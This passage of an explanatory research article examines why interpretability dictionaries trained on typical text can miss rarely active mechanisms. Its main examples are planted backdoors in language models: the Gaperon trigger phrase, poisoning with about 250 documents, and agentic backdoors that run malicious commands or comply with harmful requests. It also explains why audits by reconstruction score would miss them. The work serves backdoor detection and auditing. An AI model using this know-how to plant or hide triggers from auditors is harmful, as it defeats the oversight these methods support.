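# Rarely active mechanisms and why decompositions trained on typical data can miss them

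## What a decomposition of a network is, and what makes a mechanism rare

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Its usual method is decomposition, which means breaking a network's internal activity or its weights into many smaller parts that people can study one at a time. Researchers usually find these parts by training a second model, typically on a large sample of ordinary text, and judge the result mostly by how well the parts add up to the original. A mechanism in the network that is almost never active on ordinary text has almost no effect on that score, so a decomposition can score well without including it.

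In Gaperon, a family of French-English language models from the French research institute Inria, the rare part is known in advance. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted a backdoor in the models, meaning a hidden behaviour that only one particular input, the trigger, sets off. The models write normally until the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" appear in an English text, and then they continue in French. To train this behaviour, the team scattered 25,600 doctored texts through the training data and showed the models each one once. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) reproduce a few of these texts in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. In one, an English list of organisations is followed by the trigger and then by "écoles, centres technologiques communautaires".

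The Gaperon models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each doctored text held the phrase once, it appeared about once in 80 to 160 million tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model still learned to switch to French, and did so on 98.9 per cent of test documents.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, later trained dictionaries (a kind of decomposition explained below) on this model, some of them on text without the phrase. Training without the phrase roughly matches the position of an auditor who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger. A few dictionary entries responded to triggered prompts, and a few could push English text into French. However, the dictionaries did not show the route from the phrase to the switch, and Antoun and colleagues concluded that finding it still requires a comparison with triggered text.

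### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A language model turns each token into an activation vector, a list of numbers that its layers then rework one after another. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon the list has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. Single entries seldom mean much on their own. Most work on decomposition assumes instead that the network stores a property of the text, such as "this is Arabic script", as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A property stored like this is a feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the assumption as

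$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $x$ is the activation vector for one token, $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength on that token, which is zero most of the time.

A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and language seems to have far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which works if few features are active at once.

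Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A vector with two entries represents three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the first feature has strength 2 and the others are off, the vector is (2, 0). To read the features back, we take the dot product of the vector with each direction and set negative results to zero. The products are 2, −1 and −1, so the readout is 2, 0, 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both on at strength 2, the vector is (1, 1.73) and the readout is 1, 1, 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are on equally, their directions cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from a token on which all three are off.

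The arrangement works only if features are rarely active on the same token. If each of the three is active on one token in a thousand, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about three tokens in a million. The readout then fails on only about one in a thousand of the tokens where any of them is active. Rarer features coincide even less often, so packing them together causes fewer errors. A network can therefore hold a great many rare features, which are the ones for which a researcher has the fewest examples.

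### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a model that tries to undo superposition. It starts from a large collection of activation vectors, with no labels, and searches for a long list of directions such that a few of them at a time add up to each vector. The version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline consists of an encoder and a decoder:

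$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The encoder takes dot products and sets negative results to zero (that is what ReLU does), much like the readout in the three-feature example. Its output $z$ has many more entries than $x$. Each entry is a latent, and it fires on a token when its value there is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small on average over tokens:

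$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the latents' values, multiplied by $\lambda$. This penalty drives most latents to zero on any one token. Without a penalty like this, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct the vectors in many ways that explain nothing about the network.

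The penalty has a side effect: it also shrinks the latents that ought to be on. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a variant called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big)$$

The loss is then just the squared error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\lambda$.

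In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. That was a good result for its time, but the unexplained variance, up to 35 per cent, could include something the dictionaries missed.

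A latent is an entry in the fitted dictionary, and it may or may not match a feature of the network. One reason for caution is that the latents depend partly on the dictionary's random initialization. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares dictionaries that differ only in this initialization. In one case, with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the dictionaries shared only about 30 per cent of their latents.

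### Decomposing weights instead of activations

A dictionary describes the vectors that pass through a network, but not what the weights do to them. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one subcomponents, each the product of a column and a row, plus a remainder for whatever they fail to cover. The subcomponents are trained so that, on any given token, all but a few can be removed in any combination without changing the output much. A rare mechanism's activations exist only when an input triggers it, but its weights are always in the matrix, so they must end up somewhere in the sum. However, training determines which subcomponents matter by running text through the network, so the decomposition still depends on the data.

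### Mechanisms and firing frequency

A mechanism is a part of the network's learned computation that does one job and is used on only some inputs. Mechanisms differ from features, which are things the network represents. One mechanism may involve several features across many layers.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced how the Gaperon trigger works. They damaged the trigger phrase, restored the original activations at one place at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French came back. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) gather the phrase's nine tokens into the vector at its last token. In the middle layers, a simple French-versus-English classifier mostly classifies the signal as English. In the last layer, a feed-forward block turns the signal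 into a preference for French words, which accounts for roughly 63 per cent of the effect. The mechanism also responds to the phrase's three words in other orders. Four of the five other orders work more than 96 per cent of the time, and the full reversal works about 70 per cent of the time.

The firing frequency $p$ of a feature or mechanism is the fraction of tokens, in a stated body of text, on which it is active, so $p$ depends on the text chosen. For the completed Gaperon phrase, $p$ was around one in a hundred million in training. It is zero in a corpus without the phrase, and an attacker can make it as high as they like in text they write.

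The gap also matters in less contrived cases. A dictionary trained on general text can largely miss something a chatbot does routinely, such as refusing requests. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two dictionaries on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile, a general text collection, and the other using chatbot conversations. Both had the same settings, with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. Each accounted for about 81 per cent of the variance on its own kind of text, so they looked equally good by that measure. The team then looked for the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and governs whether the model refuses. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did. They suggest this is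 because harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile, but they offer that as an intuition and did not check it by counting. The evidence comes from one small model, with one dictionary per dataset.

### Rare features, rarely firing latents and rare behaviours

Arabic script is a fairly rare feature, making up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used for a one-layer model. The latent that best matches it fires at a different frequency. About a fifth of the tokens on which it fires are not Arabic, and it stays off on some that are, such as the prefix "al-", where a different latent fires. A latent that fires once in a million tokens could therefore represent a small part of a fairly common feature, or be an accident of one training run. A rare feature may also have no latent of its own and be only roughly approximated by several more common ones, as seems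 to have happened with refusal in the Pile dictionary.

Counts of dead latents can cause the same confusion. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it does not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and by that definition about 65 per cent of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead. A latent that matched the Gaperon trigger perfectly and fired once in a hundred million tokens would have about a 90 per cent chance of not firing in such a sample, and so of being counted as dead.

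A rare behaviour can rely mostly on machinery that is in constant use. Switching to French in mid-sentence is rare, for example, but it relies on the ability to write French, which the model uses more often. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger phrase works through components the model already uses for ordinary language. Only the parts that recognise the phrase and link it to French are rarely active. This would explain why dictionaries trained without the phrase could still contain latents for steering the model into French.

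### Three ways to miss a mechanism

Typical data is text sampled like the network's general training text, without selecting for any particular mechanism. The claim here is only that a decomposition trained on typical data can do well on its own training objective and still lack a mechanism that the network has learned. A miss may also be partial, as the Gaperon case shows. Three separate things can cause a miss: too few examples, too few latents, or too weak a training signal.

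A mechanism with firing frequency $p$ fires about $pN$ times in $N$ tokens, so a rare one may have few examples in the training data. If $p$ is one in a hundred million, the 400 million tokens that Kissane and colleagues used would contain about four examples, and the 40 billion that Gao and colleagues used for their largest dictionary would contain about 400. Four noisy vectors give little basis for estimating a direction in thousands of dimensions. If the text never contains the trigger, there are no examples, and changing the dictionary's size or loss can't make up for that.

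A dictionary can miss a rare feature even when the training data contains plenty of examples of it. The dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and a latent used for a rare feature is not available for a common feature that would reduce the error more. More text of the same sort does not remove this competition. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts systematically needed larger dictionaries before they got a latent.

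The training signal can be too weak even when neither of these shortages is severe. Training minimises an average over tokens, and a feature's share of that average is proportional to $p$. Going from 400 million tokens to 40 billion gives a hundred times as many examples of the feature but doesn't change its share. Dictionary training also makes no use of a direction's effect on the network's output, as Bricken and colleagues note. The trigger signal in Gaperon determines the language of everything that follows, but omitting it adds the same amount to the squared error as omitting a component of equal length that has no effect on the output.

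Adding latents to a dictionary can ease one of these problems but make another worse. Gao and colleagues found that, for dictionaries on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grows roughly as the 0.65 power of the number of latents. Doubling the latents therefore requires only about 1.6 times as many tokens, so with $k$ fixed, each latent fires on about a fifth fewer tokens during training, on average. They point out that if the trend continued, the number of tokens that give each latent any training signal would approach zero.

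## How rarely a learned mechanism can be used

How much these shortages matter depends on how rare a network's mechanisms get. Anyone building a decomposition therefore needs an idea of how rarely something can occur for a network to still learn it.

### Why rare features are cheap to store

A network can store more features in superposition when each feature is rarely active. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always on kept only the two most important. When each feature was off 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four. At 90 per cent it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

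The reason shows up when the loss is split by how many features are on at once. If each of $n$ features is on independently with probability $p$, then

$$L = (1-p)^n L_0 + p(1-p)^{n-1} L_1 + \dots + p^n L_n$$

where $L_k$ is the loss from inputs with exactly $k$ features on. The benefit of storing a feature comes mostly from the $L_1$ term, so it shrinks in proportion to $p$. The damage that two features do to each other when both are on belongs to the $L_2$ term, and shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. Making features ten times rarer cuts the benefit by ten and this damage by a hundred.

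Even when only one feature is on, it interferes with its neighbours by producing a faint false reading on them. As features become rarer, this damage falls only as fast as the benefit does. However, the network can filter out much of the interference because the ReLU sets negative readings to zero and a negative offset removes small positive ones.

Suppose two unrelated features each fire on one token in a hundred million. Over 15 trillion training tokens, each fires about 150,000 times, and they almost certainly never fire together. This reduces the harm from letting their representations overlap. The reduction is smaller for features that turn up in the same texts, such as two shops on one street, and when a rare feature overlaps with a common one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the same overlap does more harm for a frequent feature.

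### The "dark matter" argument

Interference therefore gives a network little reason to leave out rare features. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, argued in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that most features may be too rare for dictionaries to find. His team at Anthropic had extracted about 13 million features from Claude, including some for individual San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops in the city and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. That suggests there are at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, each rarer by a similar factor. He called these missing features a kind of dark matter, after the astronomers' term for matter they could not observe directly.

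Olah suggested only that rare features might be the vast majority, in a collection meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. He added that these features would matter less because they are uncommon, and he left open whether a much more efficient form of dictionary learning could find them.

The argument is weakest where it infers that a model has a feature for a thing because it knows about that thing. A model might answer a question about a café by combining more common features for the words in its name, for coffee and for the city. Even then, something in the weights must link the café's name to its street, and the model uses that link only when the café comes up. So the argument supports the existence of very rare mechanisms better than any particular count of features. The argument also fits the results for Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionaries usually had no latent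 for concepts below a certain frequency.

### The objection from training incentives

One argument against worrying about rarely active mechanisms is that every learned mechanism must have been active on some training text, so a decomposition trained on the same text could detect it. Training changes a network in ways that lower its loss on the training data. A mechanism that was never active on that data could not have lowered the loss, so training would not have produced it.

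Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, turn the first half of this argument into a calculation. They treat a well-trained model as having room for $M$ bits of information and ask which bits reduce its loss most, as if packing a knapsack. A bit spent on a fact that comes up with frequency $f$ lowers the average loss by $f$ bits. A bit spent on general web text saves less and less as the model grows. If the loss on web text is $C + A M^{-\alpha}$, where $C$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, one more bit saves $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. The fact is worth storing only if

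$$f > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Below that frequency, an ideal model learns nothing about the fact at all.

Their experiments showed this kind of sudden change. They trained models on web text mixed with synthetic biographies and tested whether the models could complete the biographies. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing when 1.28 million biographies made up 30 per cent of the text, but reached 80 per cent accuracy when they made up 40 per cent. Longer training barely helped. A 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Removing half of the biographies raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 37 per cent, because the remaining ones then appeared more often.

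The objection is partly right, because facts below some frequency aren't worth learning. But that threshold falls as a power of model size. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1.15, close to the 1.28 their theory predicted, so a model ten times larger should learn facts about 14 times rarer. The theory also assumes that the model allocates its capacity perfectly, and it concerns large sets of facts competing for that capacity, whereas a single rule such as "after this phrase, write French" takes up very little.

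The premise that a mechanism must have fired in training also has an exception. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bouaziz and others, who optimised training texts so that a model learned a response to a prompt that appeared nowhere in the corpus. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker can do it deliberately.

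### How few examples are enough

Souly and colleagues' experiments give the clearest numbers on how little exposure a network needs to learn a mechanism. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

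The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful backdoors raised perplexity by more than 200. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered more than their share of the training data.

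The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, or about one token in 620,000. With one trigger per document, the part of the mechanism that recognises the trigger was needed only about once in a billion tokens.

More complicated behaviours seem to need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an agent to make hidden tool calls, and no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90 per cent success rate, whatever share of the data those examples made up. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted 2,500 documents among 100 billion tokens to make an agent run a malicious command. After clean post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent), the agent ran the command on only 1.4 per cent of triggered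 prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single training run.

Memorised text can be rarer still. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into training data between 1 and 256 times each. An 8-billion-parameter model saw 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens, or one copy in about six billion tokens. It then supplied missing personal details with nearly 100 per cent accuracy when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the person's name. On three sets of test questions, even a single copy raised accuracy. Model size partly explains the contrast with Gu and colleagues' 3,000 useless repetitions. By their exponent, the threshold for an 8-billion-parameter model should be more than 200 times lower than for a 70-million-parameter one.

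Wei and colleagues disagree with Souly and colleagues about dilution. In *Hubble*, the same number of copies led to weaker memorization in 500 billion tokens of training data than in 100 billion, so the copies' share of the data mattered as well as their number. One possible reason for the disagreement is that training data contain many other biographies, which may overwrite the inserted ones, but very little that resembles an invented trigger. Another is that a test for gibberish could miss a gradual weakening that a test of recall would detect. Both are guesses, and for now it is safer not to assume that 250 documents will always be enough.

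Both teams found that models forget. When Wei and colleagues confined the inserted texts to the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor weakened only slowly under further clean training, so a network can keep a mechanism for some time after its trigger disappears from the data. They also report that post-training removed their pretraining backdoors, though they tested this only on smaller models and with supervised fine-tuning.

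### A planted trigger that did not take

Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, provides a counterexample at a much larger scale. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes 50 planted conversations in which a user writes in English, adds a made-up string, and gets a reply in German. The team included each one twice in 15 trillion training tokens, an average of one per 150 billion tokens. In preliminary tests, Antoun and colleagues found that the released models did not respond reliably to the string. They suggest that there were too few examples.

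That is plausible, since 100 documents also failed in Souly and colleagues' much smaller datasets. But the Apertus team also trained with a variant of the Goldfish loss, which leaves a pseudo-random subset of tokens out of the training objective to discourage verbatim memorisation. This may have weakened the link between the string and the German reply. The team also planted the conversations only in pretraining, so post-training may have erased whatever the models had learned. The result shows that a network can fail to learn from 100 examples in 15 trillion tokens, but not which of these causes was responsible. The weights may still contain some trace of the trigger, even though it does not work reliably.

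### What a dictionary would see

In practice, a decomposition rarely trains on all of the network's training data, so the second half of the objection, that it has access to everything the network was trained on, usually doesn't hold. Antoun and colleagues trained their main dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, while the largest pretraining runs use trillions. The table shows how many planted texts a random sample of 4 billion tokens from each network's training data would contain on average.

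| Experiment | Planted texts | Training tokens | Tokens per planted text | Expected in 4 billion tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4B model | 2,500 | 100 billion | 40 million | 100 | Weak backdoor after post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, 600M model | 250 | 12 billion | 48 million | 83 | Backdoor works |
| Souly and colleagues, 13B model | 250 | 260 billion | 1 billion | 4 | Backdoor works |
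| Souly and colleagues, 13B model | 100 | 260 billion | 2.6 billion | 1.5 | Backdoor fails |
| Wei and colleagues, 8B model | 16 | 100 billion | 6 billion | 0.6 | Details recoverable with a detailed prompt |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues | 100 | 15 trillion | 150 billion | 0.03 | No reliable trigger |

For the 13-billion-parameter model with a working backdoor, the dictionary's training data would include about four backdoor examples, compared with 250 in the model's own training data. If the dictionary were trained on 400 million tokens, there would be roughly a two-in-three chance that its data included none.

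Fine-tuning widens the gap between the data a network learns from and the data used to train its dictionary. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Researchers often train dictionaries on general web text, which would contain none of those examples, so the dictionary would never be trained on the trigger even though the network was, as the objection requires.

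Even with identical data, the network and the dictionary would not learn equally from a rare example. Suppose a trigger lets the network raise the probability of the correct next token from one in 10,000 to one in ten. That lowers the network's loss on the token by 6.9 nats (natural-log units), and the large initial error produces a strong update to the weights. A dictionary trained on squared error doesn't get this stronger update, because its loss doesn't measure effects on the output. A few hundred examples may therefore be enough for the network but too few for the dictionary.

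For models of up to about 13 billion parameters, it seems sensible to plan for planted behaviours that fire as rarely as once in a billion tokens, and for memorised details several times rarer than that. The language-switching triggers that Godey and colleagues planted in Gaperon appeared more often than once in a billion tokens. If 250 documents were still enough to plant a behaviour in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the lowest frequency to plan for would fall to one in 60 billion tokens. We can't tell from Apertus whether 250 would be enough, because it had only 100 such documents. Something learned in fine-tuning may never occur in general text.

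## Calculating what a missed mechanism costs the training loss

A mechanism affects a dictionary's training loss only through the features it writes into the activation vectors. If the dictionary misses one of those features, the loss increases by an amount that depends on how often the feature fires and how large it is when it does.

### The cost of one missing feature

Suppose a feature has a direction $d$ of length one and adds $a\,d$ to the activation vector whenever it fires. A dictionary has nothing for this feature and reconstructs the rest of the vector with an error $r$. On a token where the feature fires, the squared error is

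$$\lVert r + a\,d \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + 2a\,(r \cdot d) + a^2$$

The middle term is zero if $r$ is at right angles to $d$. It also averages out to almost nothing if the feature fires independently of everything else, because the decoder's offset removes any constant error. That leaves $a^2$ on each firing. The feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, so leaving it out raises the average loss by

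$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx p\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ is the average of $a^2$ over the tokens where the feature fires.

This is a slight overestimate, because the offset can supply a little of the missing feature on every token. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) observed this in *Feature Hedging* when they trained a dictionary with a single latent on two independent features of size 1. The latent matched one feature. The other fired on a fifth of the samples, and the offset learned to include it at size 0.2. With the best offset, missing a feature of constant size $a$ that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens adds $a^2 p(1-p)$ to the loss. This lowers the estimate by 20 per cent in their example, but by only one part in ten million for a feature that fires once in ten million tokens.

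For a worked example, take a feature with $p$ of one in ten million that makes up 5 per cent of the vector's squared length when it fires. (Lengths here are measured from the average activation vector, so the mean squared length equals the total variance.) Missing it costs

$$10^{-7} \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-9}$$

or five parts in a billion of the total variance. By comparison, the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained left up to 35 per cent unexplained, or 70 million times as much. Adding a perfect latent for the feature to a dictionary that explained 65 per cent would raise its score to 65.0000005 per cent.

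Even if the feature made up the whole vector whenever it fired, it would account for only about one part in ten million of the variance. An auditor therefore can't use reconstruction scores to determine whether a dictionary contains a mechanism this rare, however strongly the mechanism affects the network's output.

### Why rarity alone does not exclude a feature

Since the benefit of representing a rare feature is so small, one might expect the sparsity penalty to outweigh it. It does not, because the penalty is equally rare. Suppose the dictionary has a latent with exactly the right direction, and the latent takes the value $z$ when the feature fires. With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the loss from that firing is

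$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

If $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, the best value is $z = a - \lambda/2$, which gives a loss of $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. With the latent off, the loss would be $a^2$. The latent therefore saves

$$a^2 - \left(\lambda a - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = \left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

on each firing. If $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$, the latent does best to stay off and saves nothing.

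To get the average saving over all tokens, we multiply by $p$. If the feature is a thousand times rarer, the average saving is a thousand times smaller but still positive. So with a spare latent and unlimited data, the best possible dictionary includes the feature however rare it is. The L1 penalty excludes only weak features, whether common or rare.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, consider the case where $a$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. The best value for the latent is then 1/2 instead of 1, and the loss falls from 1 to 3/4. This reduction of 1/4 matches the formula. The formula also explains why the penalty shrinks latents that ought to be on. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured this shrinkage by fixing which latents were on and choosing their values to minimise the reconstruction error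 alone. The values rose by nearly a quarter on average.

A TopK dictionary has no penalty and so no $\lambda/2$ threshold, but only $k$ latents can be on for each token. If the rare feature's latent contributes a component of size $a$ and replaces one that would have contributed a component of size $b$, the loss on that token falls by $a^2 - b^2$. This is positive when $a > b$, regardless of how often the feature fires.

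### Competition for latents

Rarity matters when latents are scarce, because the best dictionary puts each latent where it lowers the average loss most.

The rare feature in the example is worth at most $5 \times 10^{-9}$ of the variance. Compare it with a common feature that fires on one token in a thousand and already has a latent. Suppose a second latent would let the dictionary distinguish two versions of this feature, and that this would save just 0.01 per cent of the squared length per firing. That is worth

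$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}$$

or 20 times as much as a latent for the rare feature. The split would still be worth as much as the rare feature if it saved only 0.0005 per cent per firing.

Dictionaries do split features in this way. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in their dictionary of 4 million and eleven in their dictionary of 34 million. Some of those eleven may represent distinctions that matter to the network, but each could have represented a rarer feature instead.

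Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the whole dictionary as an allocation problem. If feature $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ of the $N$ latents, the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss each time the feature fires. In the simplest case, every feature is either off or on at the same size, so one latent is enough and a second adds nothing. The best dictionary then covers the $N$ most frequent features and none of the others.

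The outlook for rare features is worse if common features can keep using more latents. A feature such as a position on a circle takes a continuous range of values in several dimensions, which makes it a feature manifold. A dictionary can cover the circle with a few latents or divide it more finely among many. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the number of features with any latent at all grows only as

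$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, ten times as many latents would cover only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single manifold took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

They do not know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When they trained dictionaries on artificial manifolds whose strength varied between samples, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. This result is a good reason to doubt the extreme case, but the rare feature in the example would lose its latent even if the extreme case never occurs, because slightly useful splits of common features are enough to displace it.

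The allocation model assumes that different features lie at right angles. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a related result that allows them to overlap, provided that small sets of features remain distinguishable and that each feature sometimes fires without each of the others. If a dictionary with $m$ latents has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers feature $i$ whenever

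$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where the features are numbered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all the features ranked below the first $m$, so a feature can be too rare for the guarantee even if it is among the $m$ most common. If frequencies fall as $i^{-2}$, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary needs 100 times as many latents to guarantee ten times as many features. The bound is probably pessimistic, since the dictionaries in their simulations recovered far more than it guarantees.

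Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had close matches in every larger one, and more common features were more likely to persist. This fits the prediction that dictionaries learn common features first and that larger dictionaries keep them. It does not show how rare a feature can be before a particular dictionary misses it.

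### Overlapping directions and correlated features

The formula $p\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ for the added loss assumes that features have nearly perpendicular directions and fire independently. If a missing feature's direction overlaps with those of other latents, those latents can reconstruct part of the feature. Suppose two perpendicular latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the missing direction. Together they can reproduce 0.36 + 0.36, or 72 per cent, of its squared length. In the worked example, the added loss falls from 5 parts in a billion to 1.4. Giving the feature its own latent would then reduce the loss even less, so training is less likely to learn one.

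Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify by combining a latent for "large non-capital city" with one for "in New York state". The reconstruction would contain the information, but someone looking through the list of latents would not find one for New York City.

Overlap also makes a rare feature harder to detect, because other features can produce a false reading along its direction. Even a low rate of false readings matters, because the feature is absent from far more tokens than it is present in. As a rough estimate, suppose the rest of a 4,096-dimensional vector points in a random direction. Its dot product with $d$ then has a standard deviation of 1/64 of the vector's length. The feature in the worked example is about 22 per cent as long as the vector, or 14 standard deviations, so it is easy to distinguish from noise.

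A feature with 0.5 per cent of the squared length has a size of about 4.5 standard deviations of the noise. Noise alone would exceed that size about 30 times for every time the feature fired. A latent for the feature would have to miss most of the real firings to avoid responding mainly to noise. For weak features, rarity can therefore reduce how much a latent lowers the loss per firing, as well as the number of firings. Interference in a real network is not random, so the actual figures could be better or worse.

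When features tend to fire together and there are too few latents, a latent for one feature can pick up part of another. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named their paper after this effect, which they call feature hedging. In one of their experiments, a second feature fired only when the first did, and on a fifth of those occasions. The dictionary's only latent learned a mixture of the two, with the second feature at about a quarter of the first's strength. Minimising the squared error by hand gives almost the same ratio, 0.24.

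By the same calculation, hedging is little help in finding a rare feature. When the second feature is present on only a small fraction of the first feature's firings, its relative strength in the mixture is about equal to that fraction. A feature present on one in 100,000 of those firings would contribute about one part in 100,000 to the latent's direction, which is far too little to notice.

Correlation between features causes a different problem when there are enough latents to represent each feature separately. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary with four latents on four features, one firing on 25 per cent of samples and the others on 5 per cent each. When the features fired independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. The team then made one of the less common features fire only when the most common one did. The less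 common feature's latent learned the sum of the two directions, and the most common feature's latent stayed off whenever both features were present.

This arrangement lowers the L1 penalty. Two latents, each at size 1, have a penalty of $2\lambda$, while one latent along their combined direction has a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$ for the same reconstruction. The team found a similar case in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. A latent that fired on most words starting with S did not fire on "short", and the latent for that word supplied the missing first-letter information. A rare feature that appears only with a common one could therefore have its own latent, but that latent's direction would mix the two features.

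### Tests on data with known features

The calculations so far describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Researchers can check whether training finds it by using synthetic data, where they choose the features and so know what a dictionary should recover.

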